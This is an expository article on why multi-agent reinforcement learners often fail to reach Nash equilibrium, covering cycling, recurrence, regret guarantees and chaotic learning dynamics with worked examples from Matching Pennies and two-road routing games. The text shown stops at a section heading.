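# Learning dynamics away from equilibrium in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what they mean for the safety of interacting neural policies

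## Games, learning agents and equilibrium

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts how it chooses based on past rewards. Researchers have trained such agents to play board games and video games against one another, to route data through networks and to control traffic.

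Researchers usually describe where these agents should end up using the Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The concept is attractive for predicting how a group of AI systems will behave because, in principle, an analyst can derive an equilibrium from the rules and rewards without running the systems. But the definition doesn't imply that agents will reach one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that game theorists use the concept without claiming that anyone will reach equilibrium, while reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as the point their algorithms are supposed to converge to. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems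 Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that training several agents together routinely produces oscillations, abrupt shifts in performance and different equilibria from one run to the next. A safety analysis that assumes equilibrium may therefore describe behaviour that the agents never show.

### Games, strategies and policies

The simplest kind of game has a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players all choose at the same time. In Matching Pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

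| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. Games without this restriction are called general-sum. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

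A player who always shows heads follows a pure strategy. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and a joint strategy lists the strategies of all the players. Suppose Row shows heads with probability 1/2 + a and Column with probability 1/2 + b, where a and b measure how far each player departs from a fair coin. The coins match with probability 1/2 + 2ab, so Row's expected payoff is 4ab and Column's is −4ab.

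Most tasks last longer than one move. A stochastic game, also known as a Markov game, models them by adding a set of states. At every step, the agents observe the current state and act simultaneously. Each receives its own reward, and the joint action and chance determine the next state. Each agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) below 1 for every step of delay. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning.

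A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In one-shot Matching Pennies there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just a mixed strategy. In a larger game the policy has to cover every situation the agent might meet, and researchers usually use a neural policy, which is a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs probabilities or scores for the actions.

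### How learning changes a policy

A learning rule is the procedure an agent uses to change its policy in response to experience. Most of the rules relevant here derive from Q-learning or policy gradients.

In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate, called the Q-value, of the return it can expect from taking each action in each state and acting as well as it can afterwards. After every move, it shifts the estimate for the action it took a little way towards a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. One-shot Matching Pennies has no next state, so the target is just the payoff. With a step size of 0.1, an estimate of 0 for heads rises to 0.1 after a win and drops to −0.1 after a loss. The agent's policy is usually to take the action with the highest estimate. Occasionally it tries another action to keep that action's estimate up to date,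 which is called exploration.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays, compares the return that followed each action with its average return, and changes the policy's parameters to make better-than-average actions more probable and worse ones less probable. This change follows an estimate of the gradient of expected return, which is the direction in parameter space in which expected return rises fastest. A neural policy's parameters are its network weights, often millions of them, and one update alters the agent's behaviour in many situations at once.

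### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is a policy that earns an agent as much as possible against the other agents' current policies. At a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. In Matching Pennies, no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because the losing player would do better by turning the coin over. The only equilibrium is a = b = 0, where each player shows heads exactly half the time. Heads and tails then earn the same against the opponent, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

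John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their strategies. According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), polynomial-time methods can find an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the problem is PPAD-hard (roughly, nobody expects an efficient general method) in general-sum and multiplayer games.

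Exploitability measures how far a joint strategy is from equilibrium in terms of incentives. For each agent, take what it would earn by switching alone to a best response and subtract what it earns now; then add up these gains over all the agents. In Matching Pennies the sum works out neatly. If Column leans by b, Row's best reply is to show the side Column favours every time, which earns 2|b|. Row currently earns 4ab, so its gain is 2|b| − 4ab. Column's best reply to Row earns 2|a|, and Column currently earns −4ab, so its gain is 2|a| + 4ab. The 4ab terms cancel:

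exploitability = 2(|a| + |b|)

The result is zero only at the equilibrium and reaches its maximum of 2 when both players use pure strategies. If both players play heads 60% of the time, the result is 0.4.

Published exploitability figures follow more than one convention. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the plain sum, as here. *ApproxED* (2023) treats exploitability and "NashConv" as two names for one measure. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for learning in games, uses NashConv for the sum and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability, so its exploitability figure for a two-player game is half the sum.

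A return achieved in training depends on the pair of policies that produced it, so a high return is no evidence that either policy would do well against a different opponent. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a small stochastic game that alternates between two states, Matching Pennies and a zero-sum game that favours Row, with γ = 0.9. Starting from the Matching Pennies state, the most Row can guarantee itself is a return of 4.74, but one pair of fixed policies gives it 6.71. The surplus of nearly 2 comes from Column's mistakes, and a better Column would eliminate it.

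Exploitability measures how much somebody, either one of the learners or a newcomer put in its place, could gain by departing from a joint strategy. It does not measure harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and has exploitability zero. Mutual cooperation has exploitability 4, because each player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting alone, yet most people would prefer that outcome.

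### When everyone learns at once

Suppose Column's policy never changes. Column is then part of Row's environment, and Row has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve. Garrido-Merchán states as an exact result that, when the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's optimal policy is its best response to them. The environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of consequences, and the standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning applies.

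Once Column learns too, the guarantee no longer holds. Say Column starts out showing heads three times in four. Heads is then worth 0.5 to Row on average and tails −0.5, and Row's estimates move towards those values. But Column is losing, so it shifts until it shows heads only one time in four. Now heads is worth −0.5 and tails 0.5, and Row's estimates, which were accurate for Column's old policy, are wrong for the new one. Researchers call this non-stationarity. More data does not fix it, because the older data came from policies that have since changed. Algorithms that store past experience and train on it repeatedly have the same problem.

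The way to regain a fixed object of study is to stop looking at one agent at a time. Take the policies of all the agents together as a single state. The learning rules then say how that state changes from one update to the next, which makes joint learning a dynamical system, the same kind of mathematical object as a set of orbiting planets or interacting animal populations. For two agents with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and leaving chance aside, the system has the form

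θ₁(t+1) = g₁(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)),  θ₂(t+1) = g₂(θ₁(t), θ₂(t))

where g₁ and g₂ stand for the two learning rules combined with the game. Each agent's next policy depends on both current ones. In Matching Pennies the whole state can be the pair (a, b), a point in a square; for two neural policies it is every weight in both networks. Where a learning rule remembers more than the policy itself, such as Q-values or a running average, those quantities belong to the state as well. Rudd-Jones and colleagues write the system in this way for practical algorithms and add noise from exploration, from the environment and from the sampling of gradients, so that a real training run jitters around the path that the noiseless equations would trace.

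Dynamical systems theory has terms for where such paths lead. A fixed point is a state that the learning rules leave unchanged. An attractor is a set of states that learning approaches from nearby starting points. A system may have several attractors, in which case the starting point determines which one a run approaches. An attractor can be a single fixed point or a limit cycle, which is a closed loop of joint strategies that nearby paths approach and then repeat. It can also be chaotic, meaning that the motion is bounded and follows exact rules but never repeats, and tiny differences at the start grow exponentially at a rate measured by the Lyapunov exponent. The system's behaviour on its way to an attractor is called a transient. Transients matter because one can outlast any training run that a developer could afford, in which case people see only the transient behaviour.

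One further quantity, regret, looks at an agent's history rather than its current state. It is the difference between what the best single fixed action would have earned over all the rounds so far and what the agent did earn. If Row shows heads ten times running while Column shows heads three times and tails seven, Row finishes at −4. Showing tails throughout would have earned 4, so Row's regret is 8. A learning rule has no regret, in the usual shorthand, if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on. (*ApproxED* uses the same word for the gain an agent could make right now by deviating, which is one agent's share of exploitability and a different thing.)

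### Two meanings of "far from equilibrium"

Learning agents are far from equilibrium when their current joint strategy stays at a distance from every Nash equilibrium. The term has a different meaning in physics, where a system is far from equilibrium when flows of energy or matter keep it out of thermal balance, like a pan of boiling water.

Even so, the phrase tends to conflate whether the joint strategy is exploitable with whether it is still changing. In Matching Pennies, policies can stop changing without having reached an equilibrium, and they can also get close to one while still changing.

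The first example is a pair of policies that no longer change. Row and Column both show heads every time, and both use cross-learning, which raises the probability of the action an agent has just played in proportion to its payoff (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1). Column loses every round and would win every round by switching to tails. But it never plays tails, so it never learns from playing it, and the probability of tails stays at zero. The joint strategy is therefore a fixed point, with exploitability 2, the highest possible in this game. It is not an attractor, because if Column has even a slight chance of showing tails, that chance will tend to grow. In other games, agents can settle at a stable point some distance from the equilibrium, for instance when they never stop exploring.

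For the opposite case, Garrido-Merchán runs fictitious play, in which each player tallies the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to the tally. In Matching Pennies, both players keep switching between heads and tails, in longer and longer runs. Each uses a pure strategy at any given step, so the exploitability of the last iterate, the pair of strategies currently in use, stays at 2. After 20,000 steps, however, each player has shown heads 50.25% of the time. The time average, obtained by averaging everything each player has done so far, has an exploitability of only 0.01 and is therefore very close to an equilibrium.

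Whether the average or the last iterate matters depends on how people use the result. A programmer who wants to solve a game needs only the average. Anyone who interacts with the agents while they learn, or who deploys the final version of a policy, gets the last iterate. The reward curve that developers usually watch is a poor guide to either, because it can be flat whether the policies have reached an equilibrium, stopped somewhere exploitable or gone into a cycle. To tell these cases apart, developers need a record of the policies, which shows whether they are still changing, and a best response computed or trained against them, which shows how much an opponent could gain.

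## Why agents that learn at the same time circle

Joint learning can fail to settle even when chance plays no part and both agents respond correctly to each other at every moment. Matching Pennies is small enough to show this by direct calculation. If a and b are again the players' departures from a fair coin, Row's expected payoff is 4ab and Column's is −4ab. Suppose both players learn by policy gradients and know the exact gradient of their own payoff. Row controls only a, and its payoff rises with a at the rate 4b. Column controls only b, and its payoff rises with b at the rate −4a. In the limit of very small steps, the two policies follow the equations

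da/dt = 4b,  db/dt = −4a

These equations describe a steady rotation. Suppose Row leans towards heads while Column plays a fair coin. Row has no reason to change, because every strategy earns zero against a fair coin, but Column can gain by leaning towards tails. Once it does, Row starts to lose and cuts back on heads. By the time Row is down to a fair coin, Column leans heavily towards tails, so Row begins to lean towards tails too. Column then starts to lose and turns back towards heads. The squared distance from equilibrium, a² + b², changes at the rate 2a(4b) + 2b(−4a), which is zero, so the pair stays on the circle where it started and completes a lap every π/2, or about 1.57, units of time.

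Real algorithms take steps of finite size, which makes the players spiral outwards. Each step follows a straight line tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside. With a step size of η (eta), one update multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1 + 16η². For η = 0.05 the factor is 1.04, so the distance grows by about 2% a step and doubles in about 35 steps. A lap takes about 32 steps. Two players who start at a distance of 0.1, close to fair coins, reach the edge of the square, where one of them uses a pure strategy, after roughly 85 steps. Reducing the step size to 0.005 increases the doubling time to about 3,500 steps, but the players still spiral outwards, as they do for any fixed step size.

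At the edge, the players can't go further, because a probability can't exceed 1. What they do next depends on the size of their steps. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) analyses the limit of infinitely small steps, in which a pair that starts near a corner slides along the edges until it meets the largest circle that fits inside the square, and then follows that circle forever. With fixed steps, the players stay near the edge. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that gradient descent with a fixed step size does not reach equilibrium in zero-sum games with two actions per player. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends part of this analysis to symmetric games of the rock-paper-scissors type with more actions. Once the learners have moved far enough out, every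 later strategy gives at least one action a probability of zero.

### Which games rotate

For games with two players and two actions, Singh and colleagues showed that the signs of two numbers determine whether learning can cycle. The first, u, is the sum of Row's payoffs when both players choose their first action or both choose their second, minus the sum of its payoffs in the other two cases. It measures how strongly Column's use of its first action encourages Row to use its own first action. The second, u′, is the same calculation with Column's payoffs. In Matching Pennies, u is 4 and u′ is −4, because Row wants to match and Column wants to differ. When the signs are opposite, the unconstrained paths are ellipses, and the players' strategies cycle if the ellipses' centre lies inside the square of possible strategy pairs. When the signs agree, the paths lead to a corner. In the Prisoner's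 Dilemma, both numbers are −1, and both players end up defecting.

Neural policies have far more than two parameters, but a similar test exists for them. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, give it in full, in a journal version of work that first appeared as *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018). Give each player a loss, which is its payoff with the sign reversed, and put the gradients of all the losses, each taken with respect to that player's own parameters, into one long vector. The Jacobian J is the matrix that records how every entry of this vector changes with every parameter of every player. Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S, which stays the same when rows and columns change places, and an antisymmetric part A, which changes sign:

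J = S + A,  S = ½(J + Jᵀ),  A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

In Matching Pennies, the rows of J are (0, −4) and (4, 0), so S is zero and only A remains. If the rules change so that both players win when the coins match, the rows become (0, −4) and (−4, 0), and only S remains. The players' effects on each other's incentives have opposite signs in Matching Pennies and the same sign in the changed game.

If J is symmetric everywhere, the game is a potential game. The players' separate gradients together form the gradient of a single function, the potential, even though no player is trying to minimise it. Joint learning lowers the potential at every moment until the gradient is zero, so it can't return to an earlier point and cycle. With small enough steps, a path that stays within bounds comes to rest at a local minimum of the potential or at a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum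 in others. In the game where both players want to match, the potential is −4ab, and the learners end up with both showing heads or both showing tails. It is also a Nash equilibrium for both to play heads half the time, but this is a saddle point, and almost any small disturbance leads the players to one of the two matching outcomes. Learners can also settle on an outcome that is bad for both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a potential game.

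If J is antisymmetric everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations physicists use for systems that conserve energy. The conserved quantity here is half the squared length of the gradient vector. Learning always moves at right angles to the direction in which this quantity increases fastest, so the quantity stays constant. In Matching Pennies it equals 8(a² + b²), which keeps the agents on the circle.

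Hamiltonian games overlap with zero-sum games but are not the same class. The two classes coincide when each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy and in its opponent's, with no limits on the parameters. Outside that case, they can differ. Letcher and colleagues give the example of losses x² + y² for one player and −(x² + y²) for the other, which sum to zero but form a potential game rather than a Hamiltonian one. They also note that any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who receives whatever the rest lose, so knowing that a game with more than two players is zero-sum tells us little about it.

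Most games mix the two parts, and whether the players settle can then depend on the step size. Suppose Matching Pennies also fines each player for departing from a fair coin, by 0.1a² for Row and 0.1b² for Column. The fine adds a small symmetric part, which acts like friction, and with infinitely small steps the pair spirals in to the equilibrium. With steps of 0.05, each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.99² + 0.04, or about 1.02, so the pair spirals out. The pair spirals in only if the steps are smaller than about 0.025. Letcher and colleagues make the general point that rotation can force learning rates so small that gradient descent converges in principle but is too slow to use.

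For neural policies, J changes with the weights, so S and A describe how the policies tend to move near a given point, not over the full course of training. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) instead divides the game itself into a potential part, a part on which gradient descent can fail to converge, and a part that doesn't affect anyone's incentives. The class of games built from the non-convergent part includes every Hamiltonian game, along with some that are not Hamiltonian.

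### Replicator dynamics and Poincaré recurrence

Other rules besides gradient learning also circle. Many standard rules belong to a family called follow the regularized leader, or FTRL. An FTRL learner tracks the total each action would have earned so far. It then plays the mixed strategy with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty, the regularizer, which discourages it from putting all the probability on one action. A penalty based on squared probabilities gives a form of gradient learning. One based on entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, gives the multiplicative weights algorithm, also called Hedge.

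With very small steps, multiplicative weights turns into the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. Under this equation, the probability of an action grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average. Let x be Row's probability of heads and y Column's. Heads earns Row 4y − 2 more than tails does, and it earns Column 2 − 4x more, which gives

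dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2),  dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) slow the players down near the edges, so the path is no longer a circle, but the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along it. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms of x(1 − x) and y(1 − y). The first logarithm changes at the rate (1 − 2x)(4y − 2) and the second at the rate (2y − 1)(4x − 2), and these rates add up to zero.

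The product reaches its maximum of 1/16 at the equilibrium and falls to zero at the edges, so each value in between corresponds to a closed loop. If Row starts at 90% heads and Column at 50%, the product is 0.0225, and each player swings between 10% and 90% heads forever. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) expresses the conserved quantity, for a wider class of games, in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By that measure, the learners' total distance from equilibrium stays constant.

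These learners also move away from equilibrium when they update in discrete steps. *Hedging in games* (2020) proves that when both players use Hedge in Matching Pennies, their total KL divergence from equilibrium rises every round. It reaches 20 within a number of rounds proportional to 1/η², where η is the step size. By then, at least one player gives one side of its coin a probability below one in a billion. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), the strategies still tend towards the boundary when players learn from sampled outcomes rather than exact payoffs.

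With more than two actions, paths need not form closed loops, but they still keep returning near their starting points. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved this for every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action a positive probability. If both players use FTRL in continuous time, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. The starting points for which this fails have a total volume of zero.

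The proof tracks the differences between the actions' running scores instead of the strategies. An action's payoff depends on what the opponent does, not on how often the player uses the action. As a result, a cloud of nearby starting points keeps the same volume as it moves through the space of score differences, though its shape can change. A conserved quantity, which generalises the product above, also keeps every path within a bounded region. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that these two facts are enough for recurrence. Snapshots of the cloud at successive times all have the same volume, so they eventually run out of new space in the bounded region and some of them must overlap.

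The theorem holds even if the two players use different regularizers, and it extends to networks of players who each play zero-sum games with their neighbours. The theorem doesn't limit how long a return takes. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that when a two-player zero-sum game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the learners first abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then keep shifting among the remaining ones. The learners settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

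### Mixed equilibria do not attract learners

A small push moves the players onto a neighbouring loop, where they stay, so none of these loops is a limit cycle. The equilibrium in the middle doesn't attract them either, and the same holds for mixed equilibria well beyond zero-sum games. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved that under continuous-time FTRL, in a game with any number of players, only strict Nash equilibria can be asymptotically stable, meaning that learners who start close enough stay close and eventually converge to the equilibrium. In a strict equilibrium every player has exactly one best response, so the equilibrium must be pure, which rules out mixed equilibria. Earlier work had proved the converse, so in almost all games the asymptotically stable equilibria are exactly the strict ones.

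A player at a mixed equilibrium earns the same from every action it mixes, so it has no incentive to keep its probabilities unchanged. If they drift, its opponents have a reason to change their own strategies, and those changes give the player a reason to move further. The proof again relies on the fact that learning preserves volume in the space of scores. Learners could converge to a fully mixed equilibrium from all nearby starting points only if the volume of that set of points shrank to zero. The argument doesn't apply to pure equilibria, because they lie at corners of the strategy space, which correspond to scores that grow without limit. The players' strategies can therefore converge while the set of scores moves off to infinity without losing volume.

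Flokas and colleagues worked in continuous time with exact expected payoffs. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) reaches a similar negative conclusion for learners who play in separate rounds and react to the actions their opponents actually took. Adding a correction to plain FTRL can stop the spiral in some games, as a later section discusses. Under the unmodified rules, learners have no equilibrium to settle on in a game like Matching Pennies, whose only equilibrium is mixed.

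### What vanishing regret guarantees

The same circling learners also have a strong guarantee on their regret. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that the total regret of a continuous-time FTRL learner never exceeds a fixed constant, whatever the other players do. For multiplicative weights with two actions and even starting scores, the constant is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 points over the whole history of play. When play happens in separate rounds, the usual guarantee is that total regret after T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T, provided the step size shrinks over time. Bailey and Piliouras showed the same rate for fixed step sizes in two-action zero-sum games, even though the strategies stay far from equilibrium. At this rate, regret per round goes to zero, but cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

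In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret forces the players' time-averaged strategies towards equilibrium. Row's regret per round is what its best fixed action would have earned against Column's average strategy, minus what Row did earn. Column's regret is defined the same way. Adding the two regrets cancels the actual earnings, because whatever Row won Column lost. This leaves the sum of what each player could earn with a best response to the other's average strategy, which in a zero-sum game is the exploitability of the pair of averages. If each player's regret is 0.01 per round, the averages have an exploitability of 0.02. On the circle, the result is visible without a theorem, since a and b both average zero over a lap.

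Singh and colleagues studied gradient ascent with infinitely small steps in games with two players and two actions each. They proved that in every such game, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or they keep moving while each player's average payoff converges to its payoff at a Nash equilibrium. The result also holds for finite steps that shrink over time.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the general guarantee is weaker. If every player's average regret per round approaches zero, their joint play, averaged over rounds, approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This equilibrium can be described using a mediator who draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and tells each player its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could do better, on average, by deciding before the draw to always play one fixed action while the others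 obey. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) states that if no player's total regret after T rounds exceeds R, the average of joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within R/T.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than a correlated equilibrium, in which a player must have no reason to deviate even after hearing its own instruction. Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors picks at random among the six outcomes that are not ties, and a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Obeying earns zero on average and so does any fixed action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent has paper or scissors, and switching to scissors would earn half a point on average. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.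 To reach correlated equilibria, learners need a stronger property called no swap regret, which is measured against what they would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often credit ordinary no-regret self-play with reaching correlated equilibria when it guarantees only the coarse kind.

Coarse correlated equilibria can be very poor predictions. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that one can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. This can happen in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a tie costs both players 3 points and each action has an inferior copy that works the same way but earns half a point less. The mediator picks non-tied outcomes using only the copies. Obeying earns −0.5 on average, while any fixed action earns at most −1 on average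 because it ties one time in three. The players therefore have no regret, yet each could gain half a point in every round by playing the original of whatever action it was told to play. Particular algorithms may do better than the no-regret guarantee requires. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018) remark in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* that methods based on minimising regret are known to filter out dominated actions.

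### What an average leaves out

Srinivasan and colleagues plotted learning in Matching Pennies and found that, as with fictitious play, the average policy converged while the current one cycled. The average policy is hard to obtain with neural networks. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average the policies they compute, so a developer has to store past data in large buffers and train another network to imitate the average policy. Srinivasan and colleagues cite this extra storage and training as a drawback, and they trained agents to play small poker games without averaging.

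The gap between average and current strategies can be large. When two gradient learners move around a circle of radius 0.4, their average strategies are both 50% heads, with an exploitability of zero, but their current strategies have an exploitability between 0.8 and about 1.13 throughout the lap. A newcomer who met Row at its most exploitable moment could win 0.8 points a round from it. Row's expected payoff swings between −0.32 and 0.32. If some harm occurred only when Row's probability of showing heads was above 80%, the system would look safe from Row's average of 50%, although Row would be over the threshold for 23% of every lap.

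Averaging each player's actions separately also discards the correlation between them. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where the mediator never allows a tie, both players use each action a third of the time. Someone who knew only those two averages would expect a tie in one round out of three. If the actions were routes and a tie meant a collision, that estimate would greatly overstate the number of collisions. In other games, the same method could just as easily understate how often a joint event occurs. Measuring that frequency requires recording the players' actions together.

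Low regret also doesn't determine how play moves over time. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) points out that strong guarantees about averages can hold whether the underlying play diverges, repeats, recurs or is chaotic. In two dimensions, as in Matching Pennies with small steps, continuous paths can't cross, so they end up at rest or in some form of cycle. Larger games allow more complicated motion. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that replicator dynamics in a suitably chosen matrix game can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system. Its example reproduces the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos, with learners whose regret per round still goes to zero.

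## When learning becomes chaotic

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a group of learners, even if chance plays no part and the forecaster knows every learning rule exactly. The limit comes from errors in measuring where the learners start. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ (lambda), is the average rate at which such errors grow. If two runs start a small distance d₀ apart, then after t updates the distance between them is roughly

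d(t) = d₀e^(λt)

The formula holds while the distance is still small compared with the range over which the strategies move. Solving it for time gives the prediction horizon, which is the number of updates before the error exceeds what the forecaster can tolerate:

T = ln(tolerance / initial error) / λ

If λ is 0.04 per update, an error of 0.000001 in a probability grows to 0.1 after about 288 updates. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 173 updates, because the forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the precision. Halving λ would extend it more, by doubling its length.

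The Lyapunov exponent is an average along a path, so errors can shrink for a while and then grow quickly. A system has one exponent per dimension, and the largest determines how far ahead the system can be predicted. If the largest is negative, nearby runs converge, so the initial error stops mattering.

### Overreaction on two roads

Drivers who choose between two roads provide one of the simplest routes to chaos. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study a large population of total size N, of which a share x takes the first road. The cost of each road is proportional to its traffic: (1 − b)Nx for the first road and bN(1 − x) for the second. The two costs are equal when x = b, which is the only equilibrium that uses both roads. All drivers learn by multiplicative weights, and after each round the share on the first road becomes

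x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

The number a combines the amount of traffic, N, with the learning rate, ε. If each unit of cost multiplies a road's weight by 1 − ε, then a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)), or about Nε when ε is small.

The rule is simpler in terms of the log-odds z = ln(x/(1 − x)), where it becomes z′ = z − a(x − b). If the first road is too crowded, all the drivers shift away from it in the same round, without allowing for the others doing the same. Close to the equilibrium, one update multiplies the error x − b by 1 − ab(1 − b). When ab(1 − b) is between 1 and 2, the drivers overshoot, but by less each time. When it exceeds 2, each overshoot is larger than the last and the equilibrium becomes unstable. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of attractors when a setting passes a threshold.

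With b = 0.7, the threshold is a = 2/0.21, or about 9.5. Just above it, the drivers settle into a cycle of two rounds. At a ≈ 11, the share on the first road alternates between 50% and 90%. At a ≈ 12.9, this cycle also becomes unstable, and a cycle of four rounds replaces it. As a increases further, the period keeps doubling at shorter and shorter intervals of a until the motion becomes chaotic. At a = 15, the share goes from 50% to 95%, 31%, 99%, 65%, 80% and 48%, with no repeating pattern. Each update multiplies a small error in the log-odds by 1 − ax(1 − x), so the Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of this factor's absolute value. Over the first 30 updates, the average is about 0.26. At that rate, an error of one in a million grows to 0.1 in about 44 updates.

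Chotibut and colleagues report that for every b other than 0.5, a large enough a produces a cycle of three rounds. A theorem of Li and Yorke then implies that the map also has cycles of every other length, and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close and separating again. This is called Li–Yorke chaos. It does not establish that a typical run is unpredictable, because the set can be so small that a random starting point has zero probability of belonging to it. At a = 18 and b = 0.7, for instance, the map has a three-round cycle and is therefore Li–Yorke chaotic, but one such cycle (18%, 99.96%, 92%) attracts nearby paths and has an exponent of about −0.24.

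If the two roads are identical (b = 0.5), chaos never appears. The period doubles only once, at a = 8, and above that value almost every path approaches a two-round cycle. At a ≈ 11, the share swings between 10% and 90%.

All of this happens in a potential game, where learning with small enough steps can't cycle. Here a acts as the step size, and it grows with traffic. Even if ε is fixed at a very small value, enough traffic makes the equilibrium unstable. With b = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is at N ≈ 950. One remedy is to divide the costs by N before learning from them, which keeps a small. The danger therefore lies in learning rates that haven't been adjusted to the scale of the payoffs. The effect doesn't require many agents. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) derives the same kind of map from just two players who start with the same mixed strategy and learn fast enough.

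### Correct averages, higher costs

Even when the drivers never settle, their long-run average behaviour matches the equilibrium exactly. Each round changes the log-odds by −a(x − b), so after T rounds the total change is −a times the sum of the deviations from b. Chotibut and colleagues show that every path ends up within an interval that excludes 0 and 1, which keeps the log-odds bounded. The total change is therefore bounded too, so the average deviation shrinks to zero as T grows, whether the path is cyclic or chaotic. In the cycle between 50% and 90%, for instance, the average is 70%.

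Costs do not average out in this way, because a crowded road is expensive for many people at once. Chotibut and colleagues derive the formula

average total cost / lowest possible cost = 1 + V / (b(1 − b))

where V is the average squared deviation from b. The equilibrium itself has the lowest possible cost. In the cycle between 50% and 90%, V is 0.04 and drivers pay 19% more than they would at equilibrium. With identical roads and heavy traffic, almost everyone takes one road and then almost everyone takes the other, and the cost approaches twice the optimum.

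The average regret per round is N times V, so it doesn't vanish either. A driver would do better to pick either road and stay on it. This differs from the two-action zero-sum games of the previous section, where fixed step sizes still gave vanishing regret. Reducing ε over time restores the usual guarantee, but possibly only after many rounds. If ε falls as one over the square root of the round number and b is 0.7, a population of 1,000 needs about 11,000 rounds to get below the threshold, and a population of 10,000 needs about 1.1 million. Chotibut and colleagues add that if the population also grows, the instability can last forever.

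The limits and long-run frequencies of a chaotic population's behavior can be predictable even when its state in a particular round is not. At a = 15 and b = 0.7, the share of the population on the first road always stays between about 30% and 99.9% after the early rounds. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) studies the same map using measures that describe how often a typical path visits each range of values.

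### Chaos in zero-sum games

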